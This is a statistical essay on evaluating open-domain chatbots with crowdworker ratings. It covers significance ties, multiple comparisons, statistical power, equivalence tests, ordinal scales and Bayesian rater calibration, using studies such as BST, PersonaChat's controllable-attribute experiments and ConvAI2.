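| Overall quality | Fine-tuned, 3.6 | MT Two-Stage, MT Single-Skills: 3 | BST: 4 | none: 4 | none: 4 |
| Personal | ConvAI2, 3.4 | MT Two-Stage, Random-Skill, Fine-tuned: 4 | BST: 5 | ED, MT Single-Skills: 7 | none: 7 |
| Empathy | Fine-tuned, 3.8 | MT Two-Stage, MT Single-Skills, BST: 4 | none: 4 | none: 4 | ED: 5 |
| Knowledge | MT Two-Stage, MT Single-Skills, Fine-tuned, 3.7 | BST: 4 | ED: 5 | WoW: 6 | ConvAI2, Random-Skill: 8 |

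For overall quality, three of the rules put the same four chatbots in the top group, and the next-best are 0.6 behind the leader. The lead of these four over the specialists therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of rule, but the order within the four does. These ratings don't show that the fine-tuned chatbot is better than MT Two-Stage.

On knowledge, by contrast, the result depends heavily on the rule. Four chatbots tie for first under the bolding rule, and all eight tie under Tukey's method. On the Personal axis, a tie for first means only that a chatbot talked about itself roughly as much as ConvAI2 did.

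Two chatbots can also each be tied with a third without being tied with each other. By the two-sample test, BST (3.3 overall) is tied with both the fine-tuned chatbot (3.6) and ConvAI2 (3.0), but the fine-tuned chatbot and ConvAI2 are clearly different. Printing some scores in bold suggests two distinct groups, but BST fits about equally well in either.

Some of these results depend on the assumed standard deviation of 1.2. If it were 1.0, the gap required by the two-sample test would fall to 0.28, and BST would drop out of the tie for overall quality. The gap required by Tukey's method would fall to 0.43, and the tie on knowledge would shrink from eight chatbots to six.

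Rounding also affects borderline comparisons. The published averages have one decimal, so a gap of 0.3 in the table could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4 in the data. If every hidden decimal is equally likely, there is about a 22% chance that BST's unrounded gap from the leader is above 0.33, which is large enough for the test to find a difference. One decimal is fine for readers who want a general impression, since more would suggest a precision the ratings don't have, and rounding adds only about 3% to the noise in a typical gap. But the exact averages and standard errors could easily go in an appendix, where readers could check close cases like this one.

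### Why the best of eight looks better than it is

If eight identical chatbots each get 100 ratings, the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages is 2.85 standard errors, or 0.34 points. This is more than the 0.33 points required by the two-sample test, so the test finds a difference between those two chatbots in about half of such studies. The test's 5% error rate applies to two chatbots chosen before anyone has seen the scores, not to the top and bottom of a list, because those positions are partly due to chance.

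The winner's score is inflated for the same reason. If all eight chatbots were equally good, the highest average would be, on average, 1.42 standard errors (here 0.17 points) above the true value. If the same team collected new ratings for the winner, the winner's score would probably fall even though the chatbot had not changed. When the chatbots do differ, the inflation is usually smaller, because the best one needs less luck to come first.

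The four leading chatbots on overall quality scored from 3.3 to 3.6, a spread of 0.3 points. The scores of four equally good chatbots would have a spread of 0.25 points on average. The observed spread is so close to this that the order of the four could easily be due to chance.

There are 28 ways to pick two chatbots out of eight, and the study has four axes, so a curious reader can make 112 comparisons. If all the chatbots were equal on everything, the two-sample test would still produce between five and six differences on average, and the bolding rule's gap of 0.24 would produce about 19. The published averages contain far more differences than that:

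| Axis | Pairs more than 0.33 apart | Pairs more than 0.51 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 16 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Empathy | 15 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Knowledge | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Personal | 7 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| All four axes | 47 of 112 | 21 of 112 |

So the chatbots certainly aren't all equal, but we can't tell from the ratings which of the 26 differences between the two columns are real. Even Tukey's method controls errors on only one axis at a time, and with four axes the chance of at least one false difference could be as high as 20%. The Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and stricter, divides the 5% by all 112 comparisons and would require a gap of about 0.60.

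Researchers can reasonably skip the correction for multiple comparisons if they planned a single comparison in advance. If Smith and colleagues had wanted to know only whether the classifier in MT Two-Stage improves on picking skills at random, the ordinary test would have been appropriate. That gap is 0.8 on overall quality, so it passes every rule. Researchers do need the correction if they read the whole table first and then pick out the interesting gaps.

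Corrections of this kind seem to be rare. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and recorded 309 uses of pairwise tests on ratings and similar data. Only seven of these tests used Tukey's method. Researchers may have corrected the others in ways the survey didn't record. In 39 cases, the papers didn't specify the test.

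### How many ratings it takes to see a small gap

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two chatbots with separate raters, the number of ratings each one needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ gap²

The 1.96 comes from the test's 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The gap is squared, so detecting half the gap takes four times as many ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the results are:

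| True gap | Ratings per chatbot for 80% power | Power with 100 ratings per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2,260 | 9% |
| 0.2 | about 565 | 22% |
| 0.3 | about 250 | 42% |

The 2020 study had 80% power only for gaps of about 0.48 or more. To settle whether the fine-tuned chatbot is 0.1 better than MT Two-Stage, the researchers would have needed more than twenty times as many conversations with each. That is for the ordinary two-sample test, and Tukey's stricter threshold for eight chatbots would nearly double the number needed. The extra conversations would probably not have been worth paying for, since a gap of 0.1 would matter little to anyone choosing a chatbot.

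Miller gives a more general version of the formula for language models that answer the same test questions. In one of his examples, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. He also rearranges the formula to find the smallest difference that a test of fixed size can reliably detect, so that researchers can decide whether the test is worth running.

Low power hides some real differences and exaggerates the ones that researchers do find. If two chatbots truly differ by 0.2 and each gets 100 ratings, the observed gap must exceed 0.33 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true difference. The significant gaps would average about 0.43, more than twice the real one. If journals prefer to publish significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated differences.

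Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) investigated how common this problem is in research on language and AI in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They took 41 papers presented at a major conference in 2019 and collected 117 comparisons in which people had rated a new system and its strongest rival. In 69% of the comparisons, people judged 100 texts or fewer. Each text usually received three ratings.

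Card and colleagues then simulated such studies thousands of times, using larger collections of ratings to estimate how much texts and workers vary. With the variation they found in most of these collections, three workers and 100 texts were too few to detect a true difference smaller than a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even in the collections with the least variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points required at least ten ratings for each of the 100 texts.

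These figures are worse than those in the table above, even though three workers rating 100 texts each give 300 ratings per system. The simulated workers differ in how much they favour one system over the other, as well as in how strict they are. With only three workers, these preferences don't cancel out, and showing the same three people more texts won't help. Smith and colleagues spread the ratings over far more people, so this problem should affect their study much less. Their 2020 design is better in this respect than many others of its time.

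Most researchers don't test whether the differences between the systems they compare could be due to chance. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-written text, cites an earlier review that found statistical tests of the results in only 23% of papers.

### Several ratings from the same person

The calculations so far treat every rating as independent, but many workers in the 2020 study rated several conversations. This could make the intervals too narrow or too wide, depending on which chatbots each worker rated.

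If one worker rates the *same* chatbot twice, the second rating adds less information than a rating from somebody new. When each worker contributes m ratings to an average and the correlation between ratings from the same worker is r, the standard error should be larger by this factor:

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

For example, with two ratings per worker and a correlation of 0.4, the half-width grows by a factor of 1.18, from 0.24 to 0.28. Smith and colleagues don't say whether workers could meet the same chatbot twice. If they couldn't, each chatbot's average contains one rating per worker and doesn't need this correction.

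Larger groups of related answers can increase the standard error much more. Miller recalculated standard errors for three tests of Anthropic's language models. One of them, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Accounting for these related answers roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from each study's own data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, but that range can't be used to set the correction for a study in which each person gave only a few ratings.

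If one worker rates two *different* chatbots, this helps the comparison, because her strictness or generosity largely cancels out. Miller gives the standard error for this *paired* analysis, in which r is now the correlation between the ratings that the same people gave to the two chatbots:

standard error of the gap = √(0.12² + 0.12² − 2 × r × 0.12 × 0.12)

With r = 0.5, the result is 0.12 instead of 0.17, and the gap needed for significance falls from 0.33 to 0.24, which is the gap in the bolding rule. So the rule would be about right for two chatbots if the same 100 people had rated both and their ratings had a correlation of 0.5. In the 2020 study, the groups of people who rated any two chatbots overlapped only in part, so the reduction must have been smaller, and calculating it requires the individual ratings. Ordinary error bars can't show it, so *Using confidence intervals for graphically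 based data interpretation* (2003) describes separate intervals for designs in which the same people experience every condition.

When some workers rate several chatbots and others only one, researchers can use a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the differences between chatbots and the workers' rating habits together. Card and colleagues recommend such models for human ratings, and the 2019 PersonaChat study used a related correction for strict and lenient raters. Software is no longer a serious obstacle either. The standalone library *evalci* (2026) handles paired comparisons, grouped answers and statistical power, using methods that are all decades old.

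The basic interval may also be unreliable with only 100 ratings. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the interval on simulated exams in which a model's answers are either right or wrong. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller exams. This is partly because the interval works poorly for very high and very low scores. If a model gets every question right, for example, its standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

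The problem should be milder for chatbot ratings because their averages, between 2.6 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, are far from both ends. Correcting even an error as large as the one in the simulations would widen the intervals by only about 10%. The required gap would then be 0.26 under the bolding rule and 0.37 under the two-sample test, and neither column of ties would change. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple method is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but they object that it is hard to tell in advance how much data is enough and that safer methods are just as easy to use.

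### Whether ratings may be averaged at all

A more basic objection to everything above is that averaging ratings assumes equal steps between them, so that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A rating scale guarantees only that 5 is better than 4, 4 is better than 3, and so on. Statisticians call a scale with equal steps *interval* and one that only puts things in order *ordinal*. The terms come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Most psychology students learn his rules about which calculations suit which scale, as Williams (2021) notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*.

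*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that averaging ratings can reverse people's true preference when the steps between points on the scale are uneven. In an invented example, ten people rate chatbot A and all give it a 3. Ten others rate chatbot B, and eight give it a 2 while two give it a 5. A has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.6. But suppose people reserve a 5 for a conversation they would remember for weeks, so that the five points on the scale are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Then A is worth 2 on average and B is worth 2.8. Rescaling each person's ratings to a common average and spread doesn't fix this, because the steps stay uneven.

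Researchers have argued about this for nearly a century, according to Syiem and Velloso. Defenders of averaging say that the usual tests are robust, meaning they give nearly the right answer even when the steps are somewhat unequal. Their case is strongest when a researcher adds up the answers to several related questions. Syiem and Velloso report wide agreement that single questions, like the four in the 2020 study, should not be analysed this way. Yet *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a review in which 68 of 85 papers treated ordinal ratings as interval data.

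Two other points favour averaging. If, at every point on the scale, one chatbot has at least as large a share of ratings at or above that point as another, no spacing of the steps can reverse the order of their averages. The order can reverse only if the distributions have different shapes, as in the example, where only one chatbot divides opinion. A difference of 0.6 points is also easier to understand than the output of most alternatives. A study could answer much of the objection by publishing how many people chose each number, which the 2020 study did not do.

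The older alternatives avoid assuming equal steps by replacing ratings with ranks, but they are usually less sensitive because they discard the size of differences. Some still assume more than their users realise. For example, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the most common pairwise test in Syiem and Velloso's survey, begins by subtracting one rating from another, which treats the steps as comparable.

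Syiem and Velloso prefer *ordinal regression*. It assumes that each rater has a continuous opinion that we can't see, and that four cut points divide the range of opinion into the five answers. Someone whose opinion falls between the third and fourth cut points, for instance, clicks 4. The model estimates the cut points from the data, so the steps can have any width. A better chatbot shifts all the opinions upwards, and the chance of each rating is

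chance of rating i = Φ(cutᵢ − shift) − Φ(cutᵢ₋₁ − shift)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and no shift, 6.7% of raters give a 5 and 6.7% give a 1. A chatbot that shifts opinion by 0.3 gets a 5 from 11.5% and a 1 from 3.6%. The model estimates this shift instead of a difference between averages.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021) used simulations in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* to measure how much an ordinal model improves power. They fitted ordinal models to six collections of ratings and used the results to generate artificial studies with known differences between two systems. They then analysed each study with an ordinal model and a linear one, which assumes equal steps between adjacent ratings. Both models allowed for differences between raters and between texts. The ordinal model detected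 the difference more often in every setting, and with 50 texts it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

This is a large gain, but the simulation favoured the ordinal model because Howcroft and Rieser used one to generate the artificial ratings. That made the ordinal model's assumptions true by construction and the linear model's false. They can reasonably reply that real ratings do have a fixed number of ordered answers. Another limitation is that they ran only 100 studies per setting, so their power figures can easily be off by five percentage points or more. It is therefore unsafe to assume that ordinal regression would halve the number of ratings needed in the 2020 study. The choice of model would hardly matter for a comparison as lopsided as the fine-tuned chatbot against WoW, but it could matter for BST, which is a borderline case in several ties.

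### Tied is not the same as equal

When a test fails to separate two chatbots, they may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. With 100 ratings each, the two-sample test would fail to separate two chatbots 78% of the time even if one were truly better by 0.2 points, and it would fail more often with fewer ratings.

The eight chatbots almost certainly differ in their knowledge ratings, even though Tukey's method can't separate any two of them on that axis. If all eight were equally knowledgeable, sampling noise alone would give their averages a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 0.12², or 0.0144. The actual variance is 0.048, more than three times as much, and eight equal chatbots would produce a ratio that high in fewer than one study in 400.

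Researchers need an *equivalence test* to show that two chatbots are about equal. Before collecting any data, they choose a margin, the largest gap that they would regard as unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the chatbots and check that the whole interval lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method uses two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% error rate.) A small study has wide intervals and will usually fail this test, so collecting too few ratings is unlikely to make two chatbots look tied.

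In the 2020 study, the 90% interval for a gap between two chatbots extends 0.28 points to each side, so no pair could have been shown to be tied within a margin of 0.2 points, even with identical averages. With a generous margin of 0.5, the fine-tuned chatbot and MT Two-Stage would count as tied on overall quality, since their gap of 0.1 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.38. The fine-tuned chatbot and BST would not, because their gap of 0.3 has an interval that reaches 0.58. A study would need about 620 ratings per chatbot to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal chatbots are within 0.2 points of each other.

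The margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, and a researcher who chose it after seeing the results could make almost any pair count as tied. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures whether a model's behaviour has changed, therefore fixes its margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm. Researchers who rate chatbots could run the same check by giving workers one chatbot under two names and counting how often their rule for ties declares a winner.

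## Twenty-eight chatbot settings and eight questions: the PersonaChat study of 2019

Because the eight chatbots in the 2020 study had learned from different conversations, they differed in many ways at once, and their ratings can't show which habit people liked or disliked. See, Roller and colleagues (2019) came closer to showing this in *What makes a good conversation?* by changing one habit of a single chatbot at a time, such as how often it asked questions, and having people rate every version on eight axes. The conversations followed PersonaChat, the collection of persona conversations behind ConvAI2.

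### One chatbot with four adjustable habits

This chatbot composed its own replies, unlike the retrieval chatbots of 2020. It learned from 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and then from PersonaChat. Left alone, it repeated itself, gave bland answers and often ignored what the other person had said. See and colleagues adjusted four habits:

- *repetition*, measured by how many two-word phrases the chatbot had already used earlier in the conversation
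- *specificity*, measured by how rare its words were
- *relatedness*, measured by how close its reply was in meaning to the other person's last message
- *question-asking*, measured by the share of replies that contained a question mark

The researchers did this in two ways. In *weighted decoding*, a program adds a bonus or penalty to certain words as the chatbot chooses the next one. A small bonus for rare words makes replies more detailed, but a large one makes them nonsensical. When told that someone was studying law, the chatbot with a large bonus replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". In *conditional training*, the researchers label each training example with how much of a habit it contains, and can then request a particular amount from the trained chatbot. This worked well for questions, as the researchers could set the share of replies containing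 one anywhere from about 1% to 98%.

Of the 28 settings, two had no control, five limited repetition, six controlled question-asking, ten controlled specificity and five controlled relatedness. Limiting repetition helped so much that all the later settings included it.

Changing one habit sometimes changed another. Limiting repetition cut the share of replies with a question from 81% to 50%, because many questions start with the same words, such as "do you". One of the settings for greater specificity cut it further, to 17%. A change in the ratings may therefore come partly from a habit that the researchers didn't mean to change. They measured these percentages on a fixed set of existing conversations, so the percentages may have been different in the chats that people rated.

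### Eight answers after six turns

Each crowdworker chatted with one version of the chatbot for six turns and then answered eight multiple-choice questions. More than 100 workers rated each setting, and others rated a fellow crowdworker as their chat partner. Answers were scored from 1 to 4, except for repetition, which was scored from 1 to 3. Two of the questions, on engagingness and humanness, were meant to measure overall quality.

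The table gives the scores for human partners and four of the settings. See and colleagues *calibrated* these scores, meaning they corrected for how strict or lenient each rater was. The last two settings also limit repetition.

| Axis and what the worker judged | Human | No control | Less repetition | Questions in 65.7% of replies | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness: how enjoyable the partner was | 3.04 | 2.29 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 2.96 |
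| Humanness: whether the partner was a bot or a human | 3.35 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 2.44 |
| Interestingness: how interesting the conversation was | 2.92 | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Listening: how much the partner paid attention | 3.32 | 2.47 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
| Inquisitiveness: how much the partner tried to get to know the worker | 2.44 | 2.42 | 2.62 | 2.66 | 2.56 |
| Avoiding repetition (1 to 3) | 2.79 | 2.08 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 2.84 |
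| Fluency: how natural the English was | 3.36 | 3.09 | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| Making sense | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

Limiting repetition raised all eight scores, and by more than any other change. The rise in inquisitiveness is odd, because this version asked far fewer questions than the one without control. People may not see repeated questions as a sign of interest, or the rise may be a halo effect from a more enjoyable conversation. The experiment shows that less repetition caused higher ratings, but not whether workers judged each axis separately.

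### Enjoyable but obviously a machine

The version that asked a question in 65.7% of its replies scored 2.99 on engagingness, close to the human partners' 3.04. On humanness it scored a full point below them, and the best of the 28 settings reached only 2.62. Compared with the chatbot without control, this version closed 93% of the gap to humans on engagingness but only 39% on humanness.

The study's first author, See, points out in her own account that a bot can reveal itself as a bot through bad logic or an unnatural style and still be pleasant to talk to. One worker gave a chatbot 3 out of 4 for enjoyment and 1 out of 4 for humanness. She also suspects, though the study didn't test this, that the human partners were easy to match, since people who are paid to chat in an invented character may be duller than people who chat for fun.

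Calibration narrows the gap in engagingness between human partners and the chatbot. In the raw ratings, humans scored 3.31 and the chatbot 3.07. With slightly more than 100 ratings each, that difference of 0.24 is close to the smallest the two-sample test can detect, so the evidence that people enjoyed the two equally is weak. The gap in humanness is about one point in both the raw and calibrated scores.

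Whether a change counts as an improvement can therefore depend on the choice of overall measure. Asking more questions raised engagingness from 2.82 to 2.99, while humanness went from 2.40 to 2.35. Researchers who had asked only about humanness would have seen no benefit.

### The contest that asked only about enjoyment

See and colleagues took the wording of their engagingness question from the ConvAI2 contest, which used it to choose its winner. The organisers, Dinan and colleagues, ranked the entries by automatic scores and invited the top seven teams to the human round, and six took part. Crowdworkers chatted with the finalists' chatbots for four to six turns, and the organisers collected 100 evaluations of each chatbot. The winner, Lost in Conversation, scored 3.11, and human partners scored 3.48 in the same test.

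Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, object to the automatic first step because it can remove the chatbot that people would have liked best. This worry is reasonable, since Lost in Conversation came only sixth in the contest's automatic round.

The organisers had also invited volunteers to chat with the bots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram, which is closer to real use. They ignored those ratings because many of the conversations were senseless or offensive and they could not filter them out systematically. In one conversation, the person typed little except "Bye" and rated the chatbot 5 out of 5.

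See and colleagues' best version matched the contest winner's raw engagingness score of 3.1 after training on about a twelfth as much text. See calls this only a rough indication of similar quality. The two tests had different raters and differed slightly in other ways, such as the number of turns.

### How many questions are too many

The inquisitiveness question asked how much the partner had tried to get to know the worker. The four answers were that it hadn't asked about the worker at all, or had asked some, a good amount, or too much. The best score is therefore 3, not 4. This solves the main problem with the 2020 Personal axis.

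But an average can hide how workers answered on such a scale. If half answer "some" and half "too much", the average is a perfect 3 although nobody is satisfied. The version that asked a question in 99.5% of its replies had a raw average of 2.94, the closest to 3 of all the settings, yet 11.9% of workers said it asked too much. We can work out from the average and the standard deviation that about 16% must have chosen one of the two lower answers and about 72% "a good amount". Its near-perfect average comes partly from opposite complaints cancelling out. When the best answer is in the middle of the scale, the share of raters who chose it is more informative than the average.

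These are the calibrated scores for the six question settings:

| Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Inquisitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.36 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.47 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.66 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.63 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.79 |

People enjoyed the chatbot most when it asked a question in 65.7% of its replies, but thought it listened best when it asked one in 48.9%. The difference makes sense, since a partner who keeps asking new questions is lively company but may not seem to take in the answers.

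The numbers are too noisy to establish this, however. On engagingness, even the highest and lowest of the six raw scores don't differ significantly in a two-sample test, assuming about 100 ratings each. On listening, only one of the fifteen pairs does, the 48.9% and 79.7% versions, and none does under Tukey's method. The raw engagingness scores of the 65.7% and 48.9% versions were 0.19 apart, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size would have required about 350 ratings of each version. Workers did notice the questions, since raw inquisitiveness scores rose from 2.48 at the lowest question rate to 2.94 at the highest.

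Both best rates are well above 28.8%, the rate at which people asked questions in PersonaChat. See and colleagues caution that constant questions may be less welcome in ordinary life, because the PersonaChat task tells people to get to know each other.

The evidence that a middle setting is best is much stronger for specificity. Engagingness was 2.41 when the chatbot strongly favoured common words, 2.96 when its words were about as rare as those people use, and 2.39 when it strongly favoured rare words. Its replies at that last setting were often nonsense.

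See and colleagues read 100 examples and found that a moderate increase in relatedness made the chatbot less likely to ignore the other person. But crowdworkers rated this version slightly lower for listening than the version without the increase (3.13 against 3.21), and lower for making sense (3.41 against 3.70). The researchers guessed that, compared with themselves, the workers were less forgiving of slightly odd replies and more forgiving of bland ones.

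The version without the increase also scored higher for engagingness (2.97) than the version See and colleagues used as their starting point for the question and specificity settings (2.82). The only difference was that the higher-scoring version blocked two more kinds of repetition. This gain of 0.15 is nearly as large as the 0.17 from asking more questions, so either the two changes matter about equally or differences of this size are mostly noise.

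### More interesting, but only side by side

See and colleagues expected rarer words to make the chatbot more interesting, but the ratings hardly changed. They then tested this directly by asking new workers to read two of the recorded conversations and choose the more interesting speaker. One conversation was with a more specific version of the chatbot, and the other was with the version that only limited repetition. After removing careless workers, the researchers had about 300 judgements per comparison.

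| Version | Raw interestingness rating | Chosen over the less specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition only | 2.96 | (comparison version) |
| Rarer words, conditional training | 2.90 | 56.2% |
| Rarer words, moderate bonus | 3.00 | 75.5% |
| Rarer words, larger bonus | 3.06 | 84.1% |

All three percentages are significantly above 50%. The larger ones are unlikely to be due to chance, because *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) later reused conversations from the same study and again found a clear preference (71%) for the version with the moderate bonus.

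One of the two explanations See and colleagues offer is that people have different ideas of what is interesting, so ratings from different workers are hard to compare. A worker who sees both conversations applies the same standard to each. This explanation fits the size of the study. The rating gap for the version with the larger bonus was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.34, so the ratings did not rule out a worthwhile gain.

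The second explanation is that workers rated the task instead of the chatbot. They were asked how interesting the *conversation* was, and small talk between invented characters may never be fascinating. This would explain why human partners scored only 2.92 after calibration, no higher than the better chatbots. In the side-by-side test, workers were asked about the *speaker* and told to disregard the other person.

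We can't separate these explanations with the data, because the researchers changed several things at once. The second test had a different question and a different format, and its raters read conversations instead of taking part in them. That last change alone could matter, because a reader may enjoy a surprising detail that would have disrupted the conversation for the person in it. Li and colleagues' result doesn't help, since their workers also read pairs of conversations and judged the speakers. In a better test, people who had just chatted with the bot would rate the speaker on a scale, and others would choose the more interesting conversation.

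### Separating the chatbot from the rater

The two people who reread some of the ConvAI2 conversations used the scale differently. One gave Hugging Face's chatbot an average of 2.47 and Lost in Conversation's 2.78, while the other gave them 2.00 and 2.71. The workers who had done the chatting gave them 2.80 and 3.29. All three sets of ratings put Lost in Conversation's chatbot higher, but the averages for Hugging Face's differ by up to 0.8 points. Such differences between raters can hide real differences in quality. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), ratings on most axes contained almost no detectable information about which dialogues were better until the analysis accounted for some raters being stricter than others.

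Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of a Search Strategy in Neural Dialogue Modelling*, developed the correction that both the contest and See and colleagues used. They call it *Bayesian calibration*, and it treats every rating as a sum:

rating = chatbot's quality + rater's leniency + noise

A strict rater has negative leniency. We only see the ratings, so the method estimates the other parts in three steps.

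1. The researchers state what is plausible before they look at the data. A chatbot's quality could be almost anywhere on the scale. Leniency follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in a single rating follows another with the same values.
2. A program draws many combinations of qualities and leniencies, favouring those that fit both the ratings and these starting assumptions.
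3. The average of a chatbot's drawn qualities is its calibrated score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty of that score.

In an invented example, a strict rater gives chatbot A a 3 and chatbot C a 2. A lenient rater gives chatbots B and C a 4 each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 3 | | 2 |
| Lenient rater | | 4 | 4 |
| Raw average | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Calibrated score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

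B has the highest raw average, but only the lenient rater met it. The two raters can be compared on C, where they are 2 points apart. Some of that may be noise. Under the starting assumptions, the difference between two raters' leniencies has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the noise in their two ratings adds another 2. The method therefore attributes half of the gap, 1 point, to leniency, and sets the strict rater at −0.5 and the lenient one at +0.5. Subtracting these from the ratings gives A 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and B 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so B's lead disappears. (For simplicity, this treats all levels of chatbot quality as equally plausible beforehand.)

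If the two raters had nine chatbots in common and differed by 2 points on average, the noise in that average would have a variance of only 2/9. The method would then attribute 2 ÷ (2 + 2/9) = 90% of the gap to leniency, and A would score 3.9 to B's 3.1.

Kulikov and colleagues used the method to compare three ways for the same chatbot to search for its next sentence. *Greedy search* picks the most likely word at each step. *Beam search* extends several partial sentences at once. *Iterative beam search*, which the researchers developed, repeats beam search to find more varied sentences.

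| Partner | Raw average | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 |

Calibration made greedy search look clearly worse and removed iterative beam search's lead. It could change the results this much because each search method had only about 50 conversations, and one worker could contribute up to six of them, so a few unusually strict workers could pull an average down. In the ConvAI2 contest, which had 100 evaluations per chatbot, calibration did not change the ranking. *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) applied the same correction to 29 search methods with 50 conversations each, so we expect calibration to matter there too.

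For greedy search, Kulikov and colleagues report 2.56 ± 0.98 before calibration and 2.30 ± 0.24 after it, but they warn that the two uncertainties aren't comparable. The 0.98 is the standard deviation of single ratings, so the drop to 0.24 doesn't show a fourfold gain in precision. The standard error of the raw average is 0.98 ÷ √50, or about 0.14, which is smaller than 0.24. The calibrated figure is larger because it includes the uncertainty about how lenient each rater was.

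### What the calibration assumes

The method assumes each rater has the same leniency towards all chatbots, so it can't represent someone who is generous to talkative chatbots and harsh to quiet ones, or someone who uses only the ends of the scale. It also treats the steps of the scale as equal in size.

Another assumption is that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on every axis. With 100 ratings, noise of that size alone gives an uncertainty of 0.1. See and colleagues' calibrated scores all have uncertainties between 0.09 and 0.15, which suggests that they kept this assumption. But raw ratings varied far less on some axes than others. For the version that only limited repetition, the standard deviation was 0.39 for avoiding repetition and 0.99 for humanness. The method must therefore overstate the uncertainty on the repetition axis, where the ordinary standard error would be about 0.04.

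The correction also depends on raters who have met several chatbots. If a worker rates only one partner and gives it a 4, her ratings can't show whether the partner was good or she was generous. This could affect the comparison with humans. Calibration lowered the human partners' engagingness score by 0.27 but the most engaging chatbot's by only 0.08, presumably because the workers who met humans were estimated to be more lenient than average. If that estimate was wrong, the chatbot was further from human level than the calibrated scores suggest. Other researchers can check this using the evaluation logs and the code that produced the tables, which are on ParlAI's *Controllable Dialogue* page.

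See and colleagues warn that calibrated scores from their study and from the contest can't be compared, although both used the same method and the same question. Leniency averages zero within each study, so a rater counts as strict only relative to the other raters there. If every worker in one study were half a point stricter than the workers in the other, the method couldn't detect this, and all the scores in the stricter study would come out half a point lower. The human partners' scores may show such a shift, since their calibrated engagingness was 3.48 in the contest and 3.04 in See and colleagues' study. The researchers therefore used raw scores for the comparison with the contest winner. This avoids mixing two separate corrections, but a stricter group of workers would lower raw scores too. Linking two studies properly requires some of the same chatbots or raters in both.

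Ji and colleagues chose a simpler correction in 2022. Each worker chatted with five chatbots and a sixth that gave deliberately bad replies, and rated all of them from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped workers who didn't rate the bad one significantly lower, which left 173 out of 249 in the first run. They then subtracted each remaining worker's average from her ratings and divided by her standard deviation. Unlike Bayesian calibration, this also corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale. When the team repeated the study, the chatbots' new scores correlated at 0.969 with the old ones. The correction works best if all workers meet equally good chatbots, because someone who gets five poor ones will look strict. The scores are also relative to the other chatbots in the study, so they can't be compared with scores from a study of different chatbots either.

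## Five ways of collecting judgements on the same four chatbots

Pairwise comparison largely avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters without any calibration. Raters can compare whole conversations or single replies, but it isn't obvious that either is always better than a rating. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, which shares some authors with the 2020 study, tested this by having crowdworkers judge the same four chatbots with five methods. The best method depended on how the chatbots differed.

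### Comparing recorded conversations

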